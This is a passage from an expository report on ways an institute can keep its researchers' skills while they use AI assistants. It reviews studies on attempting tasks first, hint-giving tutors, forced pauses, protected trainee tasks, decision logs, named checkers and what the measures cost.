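The test also misses decisions that have no wrong answer, such as which disease to study. Heidari and Mohseni want people to make these decisions even if an AI could predict their choices perfectly. They compare this to an election, which people would still have to hold even if a computer could forecast the winner with certainty.

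A few people can be enough to keep a skill in an institute. Suppose that each person with the skill has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, and that departures are unrelated. The institute's chance of losing the skill that year is 15% if one person has it, about 2% if two do, and about 0.3% if three do. Teaching a replacement may take longer than a year, so three is safer than two.

### Attempting the task first

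Riva and colleagues propose five things an organisation can do to protect its skills:

- decide for each kind of task how people and AI should share it
- have people attempt a task before they ask AI, where they are still learning
- set rules that slow people down in high-stakes work
- ask in reviews how people reworked AI proposals and which alternatives they rejected
- measure what staff can do without AI as well as what they produce with it

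They describe these ideas as proposals that still need to be validated, not as established practice. Other researchers have tested some of them, mostly in sessions of an hour or less.

Attempting a task before asking AI for help has only indirect support, even for learners. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, but this was a correlation. Contractor and Reyes found larger gains a week later among students who had used AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write for them, but the students chose for themselves how to use it.

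Trying a task before using an assistant may also keep people's ideas varied. *Timing Matters* (2025) reports that people who used a language model from the start came up with ideas more like the model's own. Riva and colleagues predict that teams using the same models will produce less varied solutions unless they first work independently.

Nobody has shown that experienced staff benefit from having to think before asking an AI assistant, and Riva and colleagues warn that the rule may only slow them down. Heidari and Mohseni recommend it only as good practice because, outside supervised training, no one can see whether researchers follow it.

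### Hints instead of answers

In the Turkish school experiment, a tutor that gave hints prevented most of the learning loss that an ordinary chatbot caused. An institute could set up its assistant this way, but experienced scientists are unlikely to tolerate it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and that people find ways around the restriction.

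Maier and colleagues tested a gentler method with 704 adults in Britain. Most practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance, and the full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some participants received feedback on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only guidance, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Everyone then solved six problems without AI.

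| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct answers on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test (1.51). These results are more likely to be due to chance than the paper suggests, because Maier and colleagues tested only for changes in the direction they had predicted. The usual two-sided 95% intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for the requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, where an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. People who received feedback did about as well as people without AI, so at best it prevented a loss.

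The points did not measurably help. People who could earn them used the assistant on fewer problems, but when they did use it, they still mostly asked for the full answer. An institute that rewarded staff for using AI less might get the same result. But the points rewarded people for avoiding help, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding what they could do afterwards would work better.

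### Forced pauses

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three quarters of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

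When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people followed its advice if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they faced one of the three obstacles. Only 8% of the first group and 27% of the second found the right ingredient, while people without AI found it 49% of the time. The obstacles recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the obstacles made no difference to accuracy.

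Buçinca and colleagues found that adding obstacles to an AI assistant, such as making people wait or decide before seeing its answer, reduced blind trust in it. The three versions with obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. The obstacles tended to help people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. Participants rated these versions as more complex, and the people who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong. The experiment didn't test anyone after taking the AI away, so it doesn't show whether the obstacles preserve skill.

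Agents often present a plan for approval before they start, when a pause causes little disruption. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed such plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more tiring. However, participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if one step changed. An institute that chooses safeguards by staff preference could therefore pick a less effective one.

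Riva and colleagues suggest adjusting the pause to the person, for example by requiring an independent judgement first only from people below a set level of competence. They predict that this would catch more errors than the same rule for everybody, while taking less time and reducing satisfaction less, but nobody has tested it.

### Protected tasks for trainees

Heidari and Mohseni propose that early-career researchers work without AI on the parts of research that build skill, until they can do and judge those parts independently. Senior colleagues would decide when a trainee is ready, however many repetitions that takes. Doctoral programmes could test for this independence by having students analyse data live in an examination or criticise a paper they have never seen.

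No one has followed trainees under such a rule through a doctorate, so the evidence is indirect. The developers who learned Trio without AI understood it better afterwards, which supports protecting tasks like debugging. But the Middlebury students learned more with AI, so a complete ban could slow trainees down. A sensible compromise is to let students ask the assistant to explain a statistical method but not to run the analysis. Heidari and Mohseni's rules do not exclude this, because they cover AI that does the research, not AI that teaches.

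Experienced staff could also do some work by hand to stay in practice. In the earlier model of fading skill, a professional who does 10% of her tasks alone, and learns half as much from assisted tasks as from unaided ones, ends up with a skill of 0.55 (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). If she does 30% alone, she ends up at 0.65. If she still does 10% alone but learns 80% as much from assisted tasks as from unaided ones, she ends up at 0.82. The values are invented, but under this model an institute preserves more skill by changing how staff use the assistant every day than by setting aside an occasional afternoon without it.

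### Logs and named checkers

Version and prompt logs help people trace a result but don't directly protect skills, and no experiment has shown that teams with logs make fewer errors. A full log can also be too long to read. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes keeping a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI shaped. For example, the sociologist with the farmers' survey could have noted in three lines that the assistant chose the six groups, that she reworded the request twice, and that she checked 50 answers.

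Naming the person who checked a claim makes clear who has to explain it. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists must oversee the agents they use, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work. Heidari and Mohseni add that the named person needs real authority to reject what the AI proposes. For the heat pump report, a blank space next to "30%" in the list of checkers would have shown that nobody had recalculated the figure.

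No direct evidence shows that naming a checker for AI-assisted work helps, and it could make things worse. If management doesn't give checkers time to check, they end up taking the blame for errors. Checking every sentence is unrealistic, so an institute would do better to name a checker only for the few figures and conclusions that clients will act on.

Researchers can use AI heavily and still answer for the result. Heidari discloses that Claude drafted several sections of the paper she co-wrote with Mohseni, and that the wording of the paper's central test for delegating research tasks began as Claude's suggestion. She also lists what she did herself, including writing the first draft and verifying every citation. Readers can disagree with that division of work because the paper describes it.

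### What the measures cost

Most of these measures slow people down. If a task takes one hour with the assistant and three without it, doing one task in ten by hand raises the time for ten tasks from 10 hours to 12. An institute that has already raised its targets because of AI will have to lower them, or staff will skip the manual practice.

Working without AI to protect skills would be harder on some researchers than others. A doctoral student who analyses data by hand competes for jobs with students who don't, and Hogg started using agents partly for fear of falling behind. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that researchers from non-English-speaking countries use AI writing assistance more than others, so a rule to draft every paper unaided would burden them most. Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers work out their own argument first and then use AI to polish the text.

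Staff are also likely to resent restrictions on how they use AI. Some programmers refused to join METR's second trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a scientist with twenty years' experience may find a compulsory 30-second wait insulting. Limiting pauses to high-stakes decisions, as Riva and colleagues suggest, would reduce the annoyance.

The measures could also turn into surveillance. Logs record what each person asked, tests record what each person cannot do, and adjusting pauses to individual competence requires a score for every member of staff. Riva and colleagues want organisations to use tests of unassisted competence to monitor themselves, not to screen individuals. To do this, an institute could report results only for groups of ten or more and drop individually adjusted pauses, at least outside training. If staff suspect that their prompts will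 be used in their appraisals, they will move to private accounts, and the institute will lose its record of how they use AI.
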